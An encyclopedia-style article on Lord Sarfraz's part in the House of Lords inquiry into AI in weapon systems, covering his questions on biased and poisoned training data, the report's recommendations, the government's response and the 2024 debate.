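# Lord Sarfraz and the House of Lords report on AI in weapon systems, "Proceed with Caution"

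## Lord Sarfraz, the committee and its inquiry

Aamer Sarfraz, Baron Sarfraz, is a British technology investor and a Conservative member of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament. In 2023 he sat on a Lords select committee that spent most of the year examining the use of artificial intelligence in weapons. The committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December 2023. The government replied in February 2024 and the Lords debated the report that April.

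Lord Sarfraz's recorded part was small. He asked witnesses some questions and did not speak in the debate. His part is of interest because he had invested in technology companies and was advising an AI firm during the inquiry, whereas several of his colleagues had worked in or around the Ministry of Defence. The committee reported as a body, so its conclusions are not evidence of his personal opinions.

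### Career and declared interests

Sarfraz grew up in Islamabad and moved to Britain in 2002. He had been a treasurer of the Conservative Party when Boris Johnson, then prime minister, nominated him for a life peerage, a seat in the Lords that his heirs cannot inherit. He took his title in September 2020, and from 2022 to 2024 he was the prime minister's trade envoy to Singapore.

His earlier career was mostly in finance. He was a venture partner at Draper Associates, an American venture capital firm, whose profile of him, *Lord Aamer Sarfraz*, lists a first post as an analyst in 3i Group's venture capital team and a later one as a managing director at The Electrum Group, a private equity firm. He founded NetZeroAg, an agricultural technology business, and holds a master's degree in information systems. He is also a graduate of the Royal College of Defence Studies and the Armed Forces Parliamentary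 Scheme, according to the biography he supplied for the OECD's *Lord Aamer Sarfraz*.

UK Parliament's *Lord Sarfraz* lists him as a member of the Lords Science and Technology Committee from January 2021 to April 2022. In June 2023, while the weapons inquiry was still running, he joined the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, which draws members from both Houses. He served two spells on that committee, the second ending in January 2026.

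The House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for 20 April records that Lord Sarfraz declared two interests: he sat on the advisory board of C3.ai, a New York-listed American company that sells AI software, and he was a venture capital investor. He did not name the companies he had invested in. His Draper Associates profile includes both roles and adds two more, as an adviser to the cloud computing company DigitalOcean and as a commissioner of the Indonesian company VKTR. The profile also lists his seat on the national security committee, so it dates from June 2023 or later and does not show whether he held the two further roles in April. Declaring an interest puts it on the public record but does not bar a member from taking part, and he went straight on to question an executive of the data company Palantir about biased datasets.

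### A committee for one year

A special inquiry committee is a temporary committee that the House of Lords appoints to study a single subject. It has about a year to take evidence and report. The government does not have to follow its recommendations but normally replies within two months. According to the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *New committee activity in 2023* (2022), the House has usually appointed four such committees a session since 2012. The Liaison Committee chooses among proposals from members, looking for subjects that draw on the knowledge of the House, complement the work of Commons committees, cut across government departments and can be covered within a year.

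Members submitted twenty proposals for 2023. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed the one on AI in weapon systems. Three peers who later sat on the committee had backed other proposals: Lord Browne of Ladyton wanted an inquiry into food insecurity, Lord Triesman was one of six peers behind a proposal on women in sport, and Lord Lisvane, who became the chair, supported one on the scrutiny of secondary legislation. The Liaison Committee heard the shortlisted proposers in person on 28 November 2022. On 7 December it announced that it had chosen AI in weapon systems, along with primary and community care, secondary education and horticulture.

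The inquiry's timing was partly due to two documents that the Ministry of Defence published in June 2022. The Defence AI Strategy covered uses of AI from office work to the battlefield and cited more than 200 AI-related research and development programmes. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* was a policy statement on ethics. The Liaison Committee suggested that an inquiry might examine whether the two documents provided an effective framework and sufficient safeguard, whether existing law was adequate, and what stood in the way of international agreement. It also warned that some of the year's subjects were broad and that ten months was not long.

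The House appointed the committee on 31 January 2023. The motion, which Parallel Parliament (2023) republishes from Hansard, the official record of debates, lists thirteen original members, with Lord Lisvane in the chair. The committee could send for people and papers, appoint specialist advisers and meet outside Westminster, and it had to report by 30 November.

Lord Lisvane, a crossbencher (a member of no party group), had been clerk of the Commons Defence Committee for six years in the 1980s. Lord Browne is a former defence secretary, and Lord Houghton of Richmond is a former head of the armed forces. Lord Hamilton of Epsom had served in the Ministry of Defence. The campaign group Drone Wars UK, which gave written evidence, complained that the members came entirely from the country's political and military establishment. Its *Proceed in Harmony* (2024) nevertheless credited the committee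 with several useful recommendations, though it called the committee's conclusions "hardly radical".

Lord Sarfraz was not one of the committee's original thirteen members. He replaced Viscount Camrose, whose membership ended on 7 March according to UK Parliament's *Viscount Camrose*. Sources differ on when Lord Sarfraz joined. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Debate* (2023) records that the House agreed to his appointment on Monday 27 March 2023, but UK Parliament's membership record starts on Thursday 30 March. The committee took evidence on 30 March, which may explain the gap, although UK Parliament's transcript of that session does not list him as present. The better date for his appointment is 27 March, when the House made its decision. He attended the third evidence session on 20 April.

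Lord Mitchell and Lord Triesman joined the committee on 27 April, according to UK Parliament's *Lord Mitchell* and UK Parliament's *Lord Triesman*. They probably replaced Baroness Anderson of Stoke-on-Trent and Baroness Symons of Vernham Dean, two original members who are missing from the attendance list for 7 September in the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). Lord Mitchell described himself that day as "an IT person", so Lord Sarfraz was not the only member who knew the technology business.

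### Evidence and timetable

The committee published a call for evidence on 6 March 2023 (Solicitors Journal, *Committee launches inquiry on the use of AI in weapons systems*) and began hearing witnesses the same month. Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023) reports that the committee heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions. Members also visited Cambridge and Scotland, and UK Parliament's *AI in weapon systems* lists a clerk's note on each trip.

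The hearings were public and broadcast. Witnesses usually sat as a panel, and members took turns questioning them, each on a particular topic. On 20 April the panel was Courtney Bowman of Palantir, Kenneth Payne of King's College London, James Black of the research institute RAND Europe, and Keith Dear, a former intelligence officer who worked for Fujitsu. Lord Lisvane opened by asking everyone to keep the political, military, strategic and ethical issues separate where they could. At the thirteenth session, on 7 September, the committee questioned James Cartlidge, the minister for defence procurement, and two senior colleagues. It had reached question 190 by the end of that session.

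The committee formally ceased to exist on 23 November 2023, and its report came out at 00:01 on 1 December. The UK Government's reply was due within two months, by the start of February 2024, but Drone Wars UK dates its publication to 21 February. By the government's count, the *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) had 36 conclusions and recommendations to answer.

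The debate took place on Friday 19 April 2024, on a motion from Lord Lisvane that the House "takes note" of the report. A take-note debate lets members discuss a report without voting on its recommendations. In his opening speech, Lord Lisvane thanked the business managers for finding an early date for a fast-moving subject (Parallel Parliament, 2024). Lord Sarfraz did not speak in the debate. According to his website (Lord Sarfraz, 2024), he had given a talk on "AI and the Battlefield of the Future" a month earlier, at a conference of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. In June he spoke about AI in defence again, at the AI Summit London.

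### What an autonomous weapon is

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. The UK government has declined to adopt this or any other official definition, and a good part of the report deals with the dispute over that decision.

Phalanx is a gun that warships carry as a last defence against missiles. A search radar sweeps the sky around the ship. When it picks up an object, a computer compares the object's speed and course with preset limits to determine whether it is a threat. A tracking radar then locks on, the mount swings round and a six-barrelled 20 mm cannon opens fire. The radar follows the outgoing shells as well as the missile, so the computer can keep correcting the aim. Once the threat has gone, the system returns to searching.

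In automatic mode, nobody approves individual shots. A commander decides beforehand to switch the mode on, and the crew can switch it off. The system works this way because a fast missile close to the ship leaves only seconds to respond.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, names Phalanx among the systems with autonomous functions that states have fielded for decades. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017) groups it with short-range air defences. The Royal Navy also has Phalanx, and UK Defence Journal used it as the example when reporting on one of the committee's sessions.

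Phalanx also shows that autonomy does not depend on modern AI. Its computer applies limits that engineers wrote down. A system that learns to recognise targets from training data, a large set of examples, has no such list of limits to inspect, and its behaviour in unfamiliar settings is harder to predict. Mariarosaria Taddeo, one of the academic witnesses, did not expect better knowledge of these systems to remove this difficulty. In UK Parliament's transcript, she calls the problems of predictability "intrinsic to the technology itself".

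International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to both kinds of weapon. Distinction requires a force to direct its attacks at military targets, not civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The principles of necessity and humanity limit force to what a legitimate military purpose requires and rule out needless suffering. For Phalanx on the open sea, distinction is usually easy because a missile flying at a warship is plainly a military object, but the commander still has to consider what else is in the air nearby before switching to automatic. Distinction would be far harder for a machine choosing among people in a city.

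The witnesses of 20 April disagreed about how far a machine can meet these rules. Dear thought the existing framework was enough. He proposed measuring how often people make mistakes in a given scenario and then running the machine through the same scenario. If the machine wrongly attacked, and wrongly held fire, less often than people did, he argued, it would be unethical not to delegate to it. Payne doubted that a benchmark could justify that conclusion. He thought the law contains an unresolved tension between each person's right to life and the weighing of numbers of deaths, and he saw no straightforward way to code that into a machine. Dear's test depends on people first agreeing what counts as an error, and they do not agree on this for proportionality.

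Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires a state to check, before a new weapon reaches the battlefield, whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances. For a gun like Phalanx, the state would examine what it can fire at, how reliably it separates threats from other traffic and under what conditions a crew may leave it in automatic mode.

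There are two competing standards for how much a person must do once the weapon is in service. "Meaningful human control" requires people to keep real judgement over, and responsibility for, the use of force. The Ministry of Defence prefers "context-appropriate human involvement", under which the form of involvement varies with the system and its use. According to the Liaison Committee, campaigners criticised the ministry for not explaining how to determine what was appropriate.

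Lord Houghton put both phrases to the witnesses and offered his own analysis. He said that authority to use lethal force passes down from ministers to battlefield commanders, along with a duty to use judgement. In his view, nobody can delegate that judgement to a machine. The commander instead authorises autonomy, while keeping the legal responsibility and knowing the risks and the setting. This closely describes an officer switching on Phalanx. Phalanx in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon by the definition given above. The government, however, keeps the term "fully autonomous" for weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement, and says that the UK has none and will not develop any. If the commander's decision counts as appropriate involvement, the Royal Navy can use Phalanx without contradicting the government's statement.

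The committee did not call for a halt to military AI. In UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), it agreed in principle with the ministry's aim of being "ambitious, safe, responsible", but found that "aspiration has not lived up to reality". It wanted human control at every stage from design to deployment. UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI* (2023) reports that the committee also told the government to "seek, establish and retain public confidence and democratic endorsement".

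## What Lord Sarfraz asked, and what came of it

Lord Sarfraz questioned witnesses in at least five of the committee's sessions between April and June 2023. Most of his questions were about where training data goes wrong, who checks it and how an enemy might corrupt it. He also asked about the firms that supply the software and the people the Ministry of Defence needs to judge it. His questions show what he wanted the committee to examine, but they do not establish his own opinion, and he rarely commented on the answers.

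Developers typically train a learning system by giving it many examples that people have labelled and adjusting it until its answers match the labels. They then test it on examples they have held back. Muffy Calder of the University of Glasgow told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee on 25 May that an AI component's behaviour depends on how its training data relates to the test data, and how both relate to the data it receives in real use. If developers trained and tested a system only on pictures of vehicles in daylight, a high score would be poor evidence of how it performs at night.

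### Biased data and the case for an audit

Lord Sarfraz first raised the subject on 20 April, with Courtney Bowman, Palantir's global director of privacy and civil liberties engineering. In the transcript from the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee, he assumes that some kinds of data, such as satellite, weather and sensor data, will be accurate and unbiased, and asks where the risk of inaccurate and biased datasets lies.

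Bowman did not accept the premise. He said every sensor observes the world from a particular position and through a particular part of the electromagnetic spectrum, so everything it collects has a slant. Developers have to understand that slant and decide which trade-offs to accept. For example, people use the word "fairness" loosely, but engineers have to turn it into numerical measures and may be unable to satisfy them all at once. Someone has to choose between them, and Bowman thought the public should help make that choice.

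Two reasonable measures of fairness can conflict. Suppose a system screens two groups of 1,000 people, with 100 real threats in the first group and 10 in the second. In both groups it detects 90% of the threats and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless people, so its error rates are equal. In the first group it flags 90 real threats and 90 harmless people, so half of its alarms are right. In the second it flags 9 real threats and 99 harmless people, so one alarm in twelve is right. A harmless person is equally likely to be flagged in either group, but an operator who trusts an alarm will be wrong far more often in the second. Better data collection would not remove the conflict, because it comes from the difference in how common threats are in the two groups.

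The rest of Bowman's answer was about procedure. He wanted checks on the quality of data when people collect it and again during testing and validation. He also said somebody has to maintain the model afterwards, because these systems are brittle and can fail when conditions change. He thought discussions of regulation had neglected this work. Palantir sells software for handling data, so he was also describing a need that his company could meet, but Calder made much the same point about matching data to its use.

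Lord Sarfraz then asked whether a mechanism to audit data existed, or should exist. Kenneth Payne of King's College London did not know whether there was one and was sceptical that there should be. He said that there is no single definition of fairness, that there is no agreement about which data to collect or which variables to measure, and that people reserve the right to change their minds about their values. He also argued that each side in a war looks for novelty and surprise. If the advantage comes from using new information in a new way, nobody can specify beforehand what data a force will need or how thoroughly to test it. He doubted that there could ever be adequate data.

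Payne's reasons count most against an audit that would certify a dataset as fair or complete. Even without an agreed definition of fairness, an auditor could check where pictures came from, whether two people would label them alike, whether they cover the terrain where a force expects to fight, and whether anyone has altered the files. Such checks can help even though war brings surprises, because a commander who knows what is missing from the data can better judge when not to rely on the system.

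Keith Dear of Fujitsu came closer to this view later in the session, when he answered Lord Houghton's question about the risks of authorising a machine to act. Dear said that tools for checking data already existed, and named IBM's AI Fairness 360, the open-source FairLens and Faircheck, which a colleague at Fujitsu was working on. He said that before delegating a task to a machine, a commander should ask whether people had used the available tools. He did not think the tools could replace judgement, at least at that stage. He pointed out that even cleaning a dataset can involve a judgement about values, because somebody decides what to throw away.

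In his third question, Lord Sarfraz asked which datasets deserved particular concern in weapon systems. James Black of RAND Europe named personal data and data about human and social questions rather than physical ones. Earlier AI systems had shown biases concerning race, gender and profession. Black said there was relatively little scope for such bias when a warship faced an incoming missile, but more when an autonomous weapon in a crowded megacity had to determine from people's faces whether they were a threat.

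This partly restored the distinction Lord Sarfraz had started with. A radar return is biased in Bowman's sense, because the radar detects some things better than others, but it carries no social prejudice about the people nearby. The two kinds of bias need different remedies. Engineers can measure a radar's blind spots on a test range, but an army's records of whom it has treated as suspicious may reflect its past mistakes, and collecting more such records would repeat them.

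Black added that even with an unbiased dataset, people would still need to understand how the system reached its decisions and have assurance that no adversary had "poisoned" the data by altering it so that the system learned the wrong thing.

### Tampering with the data

Five weeks later, on 25 May, Lord Sarfraz asked how to reduce the risk of adversaries tampering with training data from the outset. Jurriaan van Diggelen of the Netherlands Organisation for Applied Scientific Research wanted the development team to select the data and check it carefully. He ruled out online learning, in which a system keeps learning from whatever it encounters after release. These measures would protect the training data, but an enemy can also "tamper with reality", for example by camouflaging its vehicles in a strange way that the system may fail to recognise.

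Gopal Ramchurn, a professor of AI at the University of Southampton, gave the example of a system that learns from corrupted data and mistakes a child with a toy gun for a terrorist. He proposed securing the whole data pipeline, including the data centres that store the datasets, and said that Project Maven, an American military AI programme, had tried to do this. He also described an attack that requires no access to the data. A system may learn to rely on some feature of genuine pictures, and an attacker who discovers that feature can use it to fool the system. The risk is greatest with a "black box", a system whose users do not understand how it works.

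Calder saw a difficulty with opening up a system to scrutiny, because even a summary of what it does gives an adversary some of the information needed to poison its data. She agreed that developers who controlled all of their data would be fine, but thought such control was becoming unrealistic because they increasingly use off-the-shelf components and open-source material. Van Diggelen's remedy is therefore sound for a system that a ministry builds from its own data, but much weaker for one that it assembles from outside components. Calder also expected developers to retrain these systems regularly, so a check on the original data would not cover data added later.

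Openness can also help protect a system. Hugh Durrant-Whyte of the University of Sydney, who had worked at the Ministry of Defence, praised open-source code in his evidence on 8 June, saying the Unix operating system was almost indestructible because so many people had worked on and checked it over fifty years. Outsiders can read such code line by line, but they cannot inspect secret battlefield training images in the same way, and publishing the images would show an enemy what the system had learned from.

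### Who would do the checking

The last of these exchanges on data came on 29 June, when the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee heard from Taniel Yusef, a visiting researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk who was connected with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. To illustrate inconsistent labelling, she said that if she and Lord Sarfraz labelled the same data, they might apply the labels differently, and her 80% accuracy might not mean the same as his. For instance, one labeller might mark every person carrying a long object as armed, while another marked only those with a visible rifle. Two systems could each score 80% against a different set of labels and choose different targets.

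Yusef later explained how a simple classifier works. It plots data as points on a graph, with a mathematical boundary between the classes, and classifies a new point by the side on which it falls. In a second example, a program calculated a score for each of several classes and chose the highest. It identified a cat as a dog, even though the calculation was correct. Yusef feared the same kind of error in an attack, after which people on the ground would report dead civilians while the weapon's record showed that the mathematics had identified a military base.

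Lord Sarfraz remarked that he had recently seen a dog and thought it was a cat, and that "it happens with humans as well". Yusef replied that she assumed he had not shot it. His remark resembles Dear's argument in April that machines should be compared with human error. It is the closest he came in these exchanges to giving a view about machines and people, but it was a passing joke and it would be wrong to build a position on it. The comparison also omits that a software mistake can be repeated by every weapon running the same software, while a soldier's mistake is usually confined to that soldier.

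At the end of the session he asked whether enough work was being done on auditing datasets. Laura Nolan, a software engineer who had left Google over its work on Project Maven, said that as far as she knew there were few sizeable military datasets, and that those were private to the forces that had collected them. She did not think standard collections of faces or English text were particularly helpful for building weapons. Developers would need data from combat, which is hard to collect because combat is fairly rare.

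Lord Sarfraz widened the question to datasets of any kind and asked whether third parties, such as the big auditing firms, were checking them. Nolan knew of individual researchers who looked for bias, including one at UCD who had worked on collections of images, but called the coverage "patchwork". Lord Sarfraz asked why the big firms were not checking datasets. "Nobody is paying them to do it," she said, adding that they probably lacked the skills. Lord Lisvane then closed the session for lack of time.

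Nolan's objection is more practical than Payne's and probably easier to overcome. Payne doubted that people could agree on a standard, whereas Nolan said that audits had no paying customer, few firms were qualified to do them, and outsiders had no access to military data. A defence ministry could change much of this by paying for audits and letting cleared auditors see the data. On 8 June, Durrant-Whyte had suggested a model for civilian AI in which regulators would control how people use data and require tests across different communities, much as they require clinical trials for medicines. He expected military regulation to be much harder.

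### Suppliers and skilled people

A ministry that buys its AI from a few large companies may not be free to inspect or replace it. On 20 April Lord Sarfraz, a venture capital investor, mentioned videos of Royal Marines flying with jet packs from an early-stage business. He expected AI, by contrast, to come as whole platforms from large technology companies. He asked Bowman whether the armed forces risked high switching costs and lock-in, and how to encourage a more diverse supply base.

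Bowman recommended open technologies with interfaces that let customers plug in other firms' products. Common data standards would let a customer move its data from one system to another. He said companies that want to win on merit should welcome this. Dear agreed that the ministry should require open standards, particularly for data, in all its tenders. Such standards help with only part of the problem, because a ministry that can export its images and labels may still have no right to the model a supplier trained on them, and would then have to pay for the training again. The contract would need separate terms for ownership of the data and of the model.

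On 11 May, when the war historian Sir Lawrence Freedman gave evidence to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee, Lord Sarfraz asked what in-house capability the ministry would ideally have to make the right decisions about procurement and partnerships. He added that the ministry had some great technologists, but private firms could tempt them away with big pay packages, home working, "bean bags, sleep pods, granola dispensers and so on".

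Freedman pointed to GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. It appeared able to pay more than the rest of the civil service, but he thought its intellectual excellence and sense of important work mattered more. Some people left for private firms and later came back. He did not claim to know how much the ministry needed to do itself, and he expected it to rely on partnerships for a lot of the work. It would still need good people with enough authority to assess what it was buying. Without them, he warned, it might pay contractors to do what they would have done anyway. Lord Lisvane promised that these questions would come up again when ministers appeared.

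Lord Sarfraz raised another aspect of the same shortage on 8 June. Durrant-Whyte had told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee that AI was hugely overhyped and had not fundamentally changed. Lord Sarfraz replied that the hype had itself made a difference by drawing many more people into the open-source community. He suggested that some of the cleverest technologists in the world would not pass the vetting needed to work in the ministry. He asked Lord Sedwill, a former national security adviser, how the government had engaged with such people.

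Lord Sedwill said that some of the best people had been unwilling to work on defence for ethical reasons, though he suspected that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had changed some of their attitudes. Nationality and vetting would always matter in secure areas, but he thought those areas were a small fraction of the whole. He expected most military algorithms to begin as about 90% civilian, with defence enhancements added. This would let unvetted people contribute to the civilian part, although he described no particular arrangement for working with them. It would also worsen the problem Calder had described, because the ministry would control less of the data its systems had learned from.

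### The ministry's answer and the debate

Lord Sarfraz attended the session of 7 September, when the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee questioned the Ministry of Defence, but he asked no questions. Lord Mitchell took up the subject of data. Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes, deputy commander of UK Strategic Command, gave the example of images that show tanks against only one kind of background.

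A system trained on such a collection may learn the background instead of the tank. If every tank in the training pictures stands on sand, the system may treat sand as a sign of a tank, and so miss a tank in a wood or find one in an empty stretch of desert. Testing will not expose the fault if the test pictures come from the same collection. In a note to her June evidence, Yusef had described a similar failure, in which a system comes to identify the background noise better than the object, does well in the laboratory and fails only in the field. She pointed out that this could mislead a buyer.

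Developers can try to fill such gaps by adding synthetic data, which is artificially made, such as generated pictures of the same tank in snow, in woodland or between houses. Lord Browne objected that synthetic data carries biases too. Whoever makes the pictures decides how snow looks, where a crew would hide and how much of the tank remains visible, and an image generator trained on the original photographs may reproduce their gaps. Synthetic pictures are still useful for widening a narrow collection, but much less useful for proving that this has worked, which requires real pictures from places not used in training. In May, van Diggelen had also recommended red teaming, in which people outside the development team look for realistic cases that the team failed to consider.

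People choose, label and test training data at the design stage, so the committee's call for human control from design onwards covers the faults the witnesses had described.

Lord Sarfraz did not speak when the Lords debated the report on 19 April 2024, according to the proceedings republished by Parallel Parliament, though seven other members of the committee did. His talks that year suggest he was still interested in the subject, but the debate does not show which recommendations he personally supported.

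## Defining autonomous weapons, keeping human control and agreeing new law

The government accepted much of the committee's advice about data and training. It rejected two of the committee's central proposals, an official definition of autonomous weapons and early agreement on an international instrument to regulate them. The committee and the ministry used nearly the same words about human control, but the committee wanted more proof than the ministry offered.

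### An official definition

The committee proposed two operational definitions, which are quoted in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (UK Government, 2024). A fully autonomous system is one that, "once activated, can identify, select, and engage targets with lethal force" without further operator intervention. A partially autonomous system has "varying degrees of decision-making autonomy in critical functions", such as identifying or intercepting a target. The committee wanted both definitions because autonomy comes in degrees, and a weapon may have it for one function but not another.

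The committee argued that without a definition of autonomous weapons, the UK could not make meaningful policy or take a full part in international talks. Other states had written flexible definitions that did not depend on a particular technology. The UK had once had a definition, but it covered only systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". *Lords AI committee*, by the campaign group Article 36, placed such systems in the realm of science fiction. In 2018 an earlier Lords committee had criticised the definition for putting the UK out of step with other states.

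The ministry's most precise objection was that the new definitions classified systems by what they could do, regardless of the controls people placed on them. Suppose a drone has software that could choose and attack a target alone, but the ministry has locked it so that an operator must approve every shot. On one reading, the drone is still fully autonomous because it "can" attack without approval. The government feared that a ban based on such a definition would cover weapons like this. Drafters could meet the objection by defining autonomy by the mode in which a force uses a weapon instead of the weapon's capacity. Ministers would still have had to explain Phalanx, which appears to fit the committee's wording for a fully autonomous system.

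The government's larger concern was that people in the international debate tended to treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain systems. It said this "represents a threat to UK Defence interests" and that Russia's war in Ukraine made the timing worse. It expected adversaries to use legal instruments to hold back legitimate research while they pursued unsafe systems themselves. Drone Wars UK was incredulous at the suggestion that adopting a definition could make the UK more vulnerable to Russian military action.

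The ministry had also told the committee that a narrow definition would soon be out of date. Lord Browne devoted his speech in the April debate to this dispute (Hansard, 2024). He replied that even a provisional definition would be useful. It could change with the technology, and people outside the ministry would no longer have to guess what the government currently thought. The government apparently used NATO's definition of "autonomous", but that left terms such as "goals" and "parameters" undefined. Lord Browne also recalled Mariarosaria Taddeo's warning that the present vagueness lets unscrupulous states develop autonomous weapons without ever describing them as such. If she is right, the lack of a definition helps the adversaries that worried the ministry.

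Earl Attlee, a Conservative who had not sat on the committee, was relaxed about the ministry's reluctance to define autonomous weapons, because a definition might exclude unforeseen developments. Baroness Anderson, speaking for the Labour opposition, thought the lack of a definition must make conversations with allies and industry harder, and asked whether the government would consider an agreed framework instead. The minister, the Earl of Minto, did not take up that idea. He said that international humanitarian law already governs these weapons, so defining them would not strengthen their lawful use. Even if he was right, the committee had also wanted a definition so that Parliament and allies could tell which weapons a policy covered.

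In a UK Parliament transcript, Noam Lubell, one of the committee's witnesses, prefers basic principles and rules that apply to any system a force uses, however it is defined. He points out that the definitions focus on weapons, while some of the concerns arise earlier in the targeting process, when software identifies objects. Even a good definition of an autonomous weapon would not cover a program that only draws up a list of targets for people to approve. The most troubling reports from Gaza and Iran have been about such programs.

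In the April 2024 debate, Baroness Anderson did not promise that a Labour government would adopt a definition of autonomous weapons. Labour won the general election that July, and the UK still has no official definition.

### Human control in practice

The committee and the government agreed that nobody can transfer accountability for an attack to a machine. The committee called for human control from design to deployment, especially over selecting and attacking targets. It conceded that "context-appropriate" control is difficult to define. Any minimum level would depend on the system's complexity and transparency, its operator's training, and when, where and for how long it was deployed.

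The UK Government described human involvement as the sum of many judgements, some made far from the battlefield. Before a weapon is used, people set policy, test the system and train its operators. During use they choose targets, set the system's parameters and monitor it. Afterwards they investigate what happened and update the system. The government suggested that a battle at sea, or a high-speed defence against air attack, might justify more autonomy than fighting in a complex urban area.

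A commander might restrict an armed drone to attacking tanks in one valley for one hour, with nobody approving the individual attacks. The ministry could reasonably call that human involvement, because people designed and tested the drone and the commander set its limits. But none of those people would know what the drone was about to find in the valley, so the committee had good reason to emphasise the moment when a weapon selects and attacks a target.

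Earl Attlee described such a case to the House. An officer controls a drone and makes the final decision on whether to attack. He has read in an intelligence summary that the enemy's cohesion is fragile. The drone then finds an armoured battalion group parked close together in the open, without camouflage, while its soldiers sit around campfires a few hundred metres away. A competent officer would realise that the unit had given up and should not be attacked. A drone with AI might detect only a large number of enemy vehicles.

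His second example, by contrast, gave a reason to use autonomous weapons. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links that carry pictures from a drone and instructions to it. An army fighting for survival may have drones that could find and attack targets without the link. Unless a treaty forbade it, Attlee said, that army would have to let them do so, or it would lose the war or suffer heavy casualties. Lord Mitchell told the House that the American company Anduril already had weapons in use in Ukraine that could hover and then identify a target.

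Lord Clement-Jones thought that Attlee had in a sense argued against himself. The two examples describe the same drone on different days, and together they are a hard test of context-appropriate involvement. Jamming cuts off the officer who would have recognised the surrender. Limits set before launch would not prevent the attack, because the battalion is in the right place and has the right kind of vehicles. The commander could instruct the drone to break off whenever it lost contact, but then the enemy could defeat it by jamming. Otherwise the commander must accept some risk of attacking people who have surrendered, and neither the committee nor the ministry said how much risk is acceptable.

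The committee also wanted the government to demonstrate to Parliament that it had an effective system of Article 36 reviews, with thresholds that would trigger a new review of a weapon that continues to learn after deployment. The ministry agreed that its review process would have to adapt to learning systems. It said a new review would be appropriate if an update caused "material changes" to a weapon, but gave no threshold. A learning system can change substantially through a series of small updates, none of which is material on its own. A workable rule might require a new review after a fixed number of operating hours, or when the system's results on a standard test changed by more than a set amount.

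The committee and the government disagreed less about operators. The committee said operators needed enough technical knowledge to override a system with confidence. The government agreed, but said an operator need not know as much as a software engineer. It was exploring a separate trade of "AI-enabled military operator", with licences and regular recertification, which Lord Lisvane welcomed in the debate. Lord Houghton said the committee had come to understand that the armed forces of "more civilised societies" already regulate lethal force remarkably well. He thought that where an ethical or legal constraint applied, a person would nearly always make the decision.

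Several peers cited Gaza as evidence that a human decision can become a formality. Baroness Hodgson of Abinger, a Conservative member of the committee, referred to reports that people using the Israeli targeting system Lavender had spent 20 seconds considering each target. The Bishop of Newcastle spoke of a database that had identified 37,000 potential targets by their "apparent links" to an enemy. If both figures refer to the same system, one person could have checked the whole list in about 206 hours. A 20-second check might catch an obvious mistake in a name, but it would leave almost no time to examine why the software had chosen someone. Both figures come from press reports, which the committee had not investigated.

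The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 raised similar doubts. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reported that Palantir's Maven system had helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is at least one every 86 seconds, but many people can check targets at once, so the rate does not show how long anyone spent on each. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. American officials cited in press reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had published no findings by 26 November, and Palantir says there is no evidence against its software. If the officials are right, the checks failed partly because people ignored warnings, and anyone who checked the machine's suggestion against the same outdated intelligence would have found nothing wrong.

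In its reply, the government promised to publish a set of rules for the UK's own forces, called "Dependable AI in Defence", in early 2024. The rules were to turn the ministry's ethical principles into procedures, with named responsibilities and a system of reporting. The ministry published the main directive in November 2024, under the Labour government, as Joint Service Publication 936. It directs the ministry and the armed forces, but it is internal policy that the ministry can revise without a vote in Parliament, so it does not provide the demonstration to Parliament that the committee had requested.

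### A new international instrument

The committee called for "swift agreement of an effective international instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. States would first agree what a system must do to comply with international humanitarian law, then prohibit systems that could not comply. People would have to remain the moral agents in any use of force. According to UK Parliament's summary of the report, the instrument could be legally binding or a non-binding clarification of existing law, and the priority is to reach an effective agreement quickly.

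The government held that existing law was enough because it applies to every weapon, whatever the technology. It preferred to continue talks in the group of government experts that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The committee had called this preference "surprising", since a year of discussion in the group had produced no substantive results, as Drone Wars UK reported. The government pointed to its own record in the group. In March 2023 it had co-sponsored draft articles to prevent weapons that by their nature could not be used lawfully. In May it had joined 51 other states in stating that existing law already prohibited some weapons. Later that year it had agreed to a mandate for the group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The UK also supported a UN General Assembly resolution that November on the urgency of the problem.

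The two sides were therefore closer in practice than they sounded in the debate. Both thought that weapons unable to comply with the law were unacceptable, and the committee had not demanded a binding text. Even so, the Earl of Minto told the Lords that swift agreement on a legal instrument "would be a gift to our adversaries", because states that ignore the law could use a definition to constrain those that respect it.

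The Earl of Erroll, a crossbencher, gave the example of the ban on cluster munitions, which he supported. The UK had joined it, but several important military powers, including one of the UK's allies, had not. A country that obeys its treaties can therefore give up a weapon that its enemies keep. This is a real disadvantage, but it arises mainly when states negotiate a treaty without the major military powers. CCW decisions need consensus, so the UK could have blocked any text there that bound it unfairly.

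Lord Hamilton, who had signed the report, admitted that he supported this part of it less than he perhaps should, and said he was "absolutely certain that nothing whatever is going to happen". Earl Attlee expected a treaty to be hard to negotiate while armies were using drones in a high-intensity war. Lord Stevens of Birmingham, a crossbencher, preferred the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 countries, including the United States, France and the UK, had endorsed its principles, but Russia and China had not.

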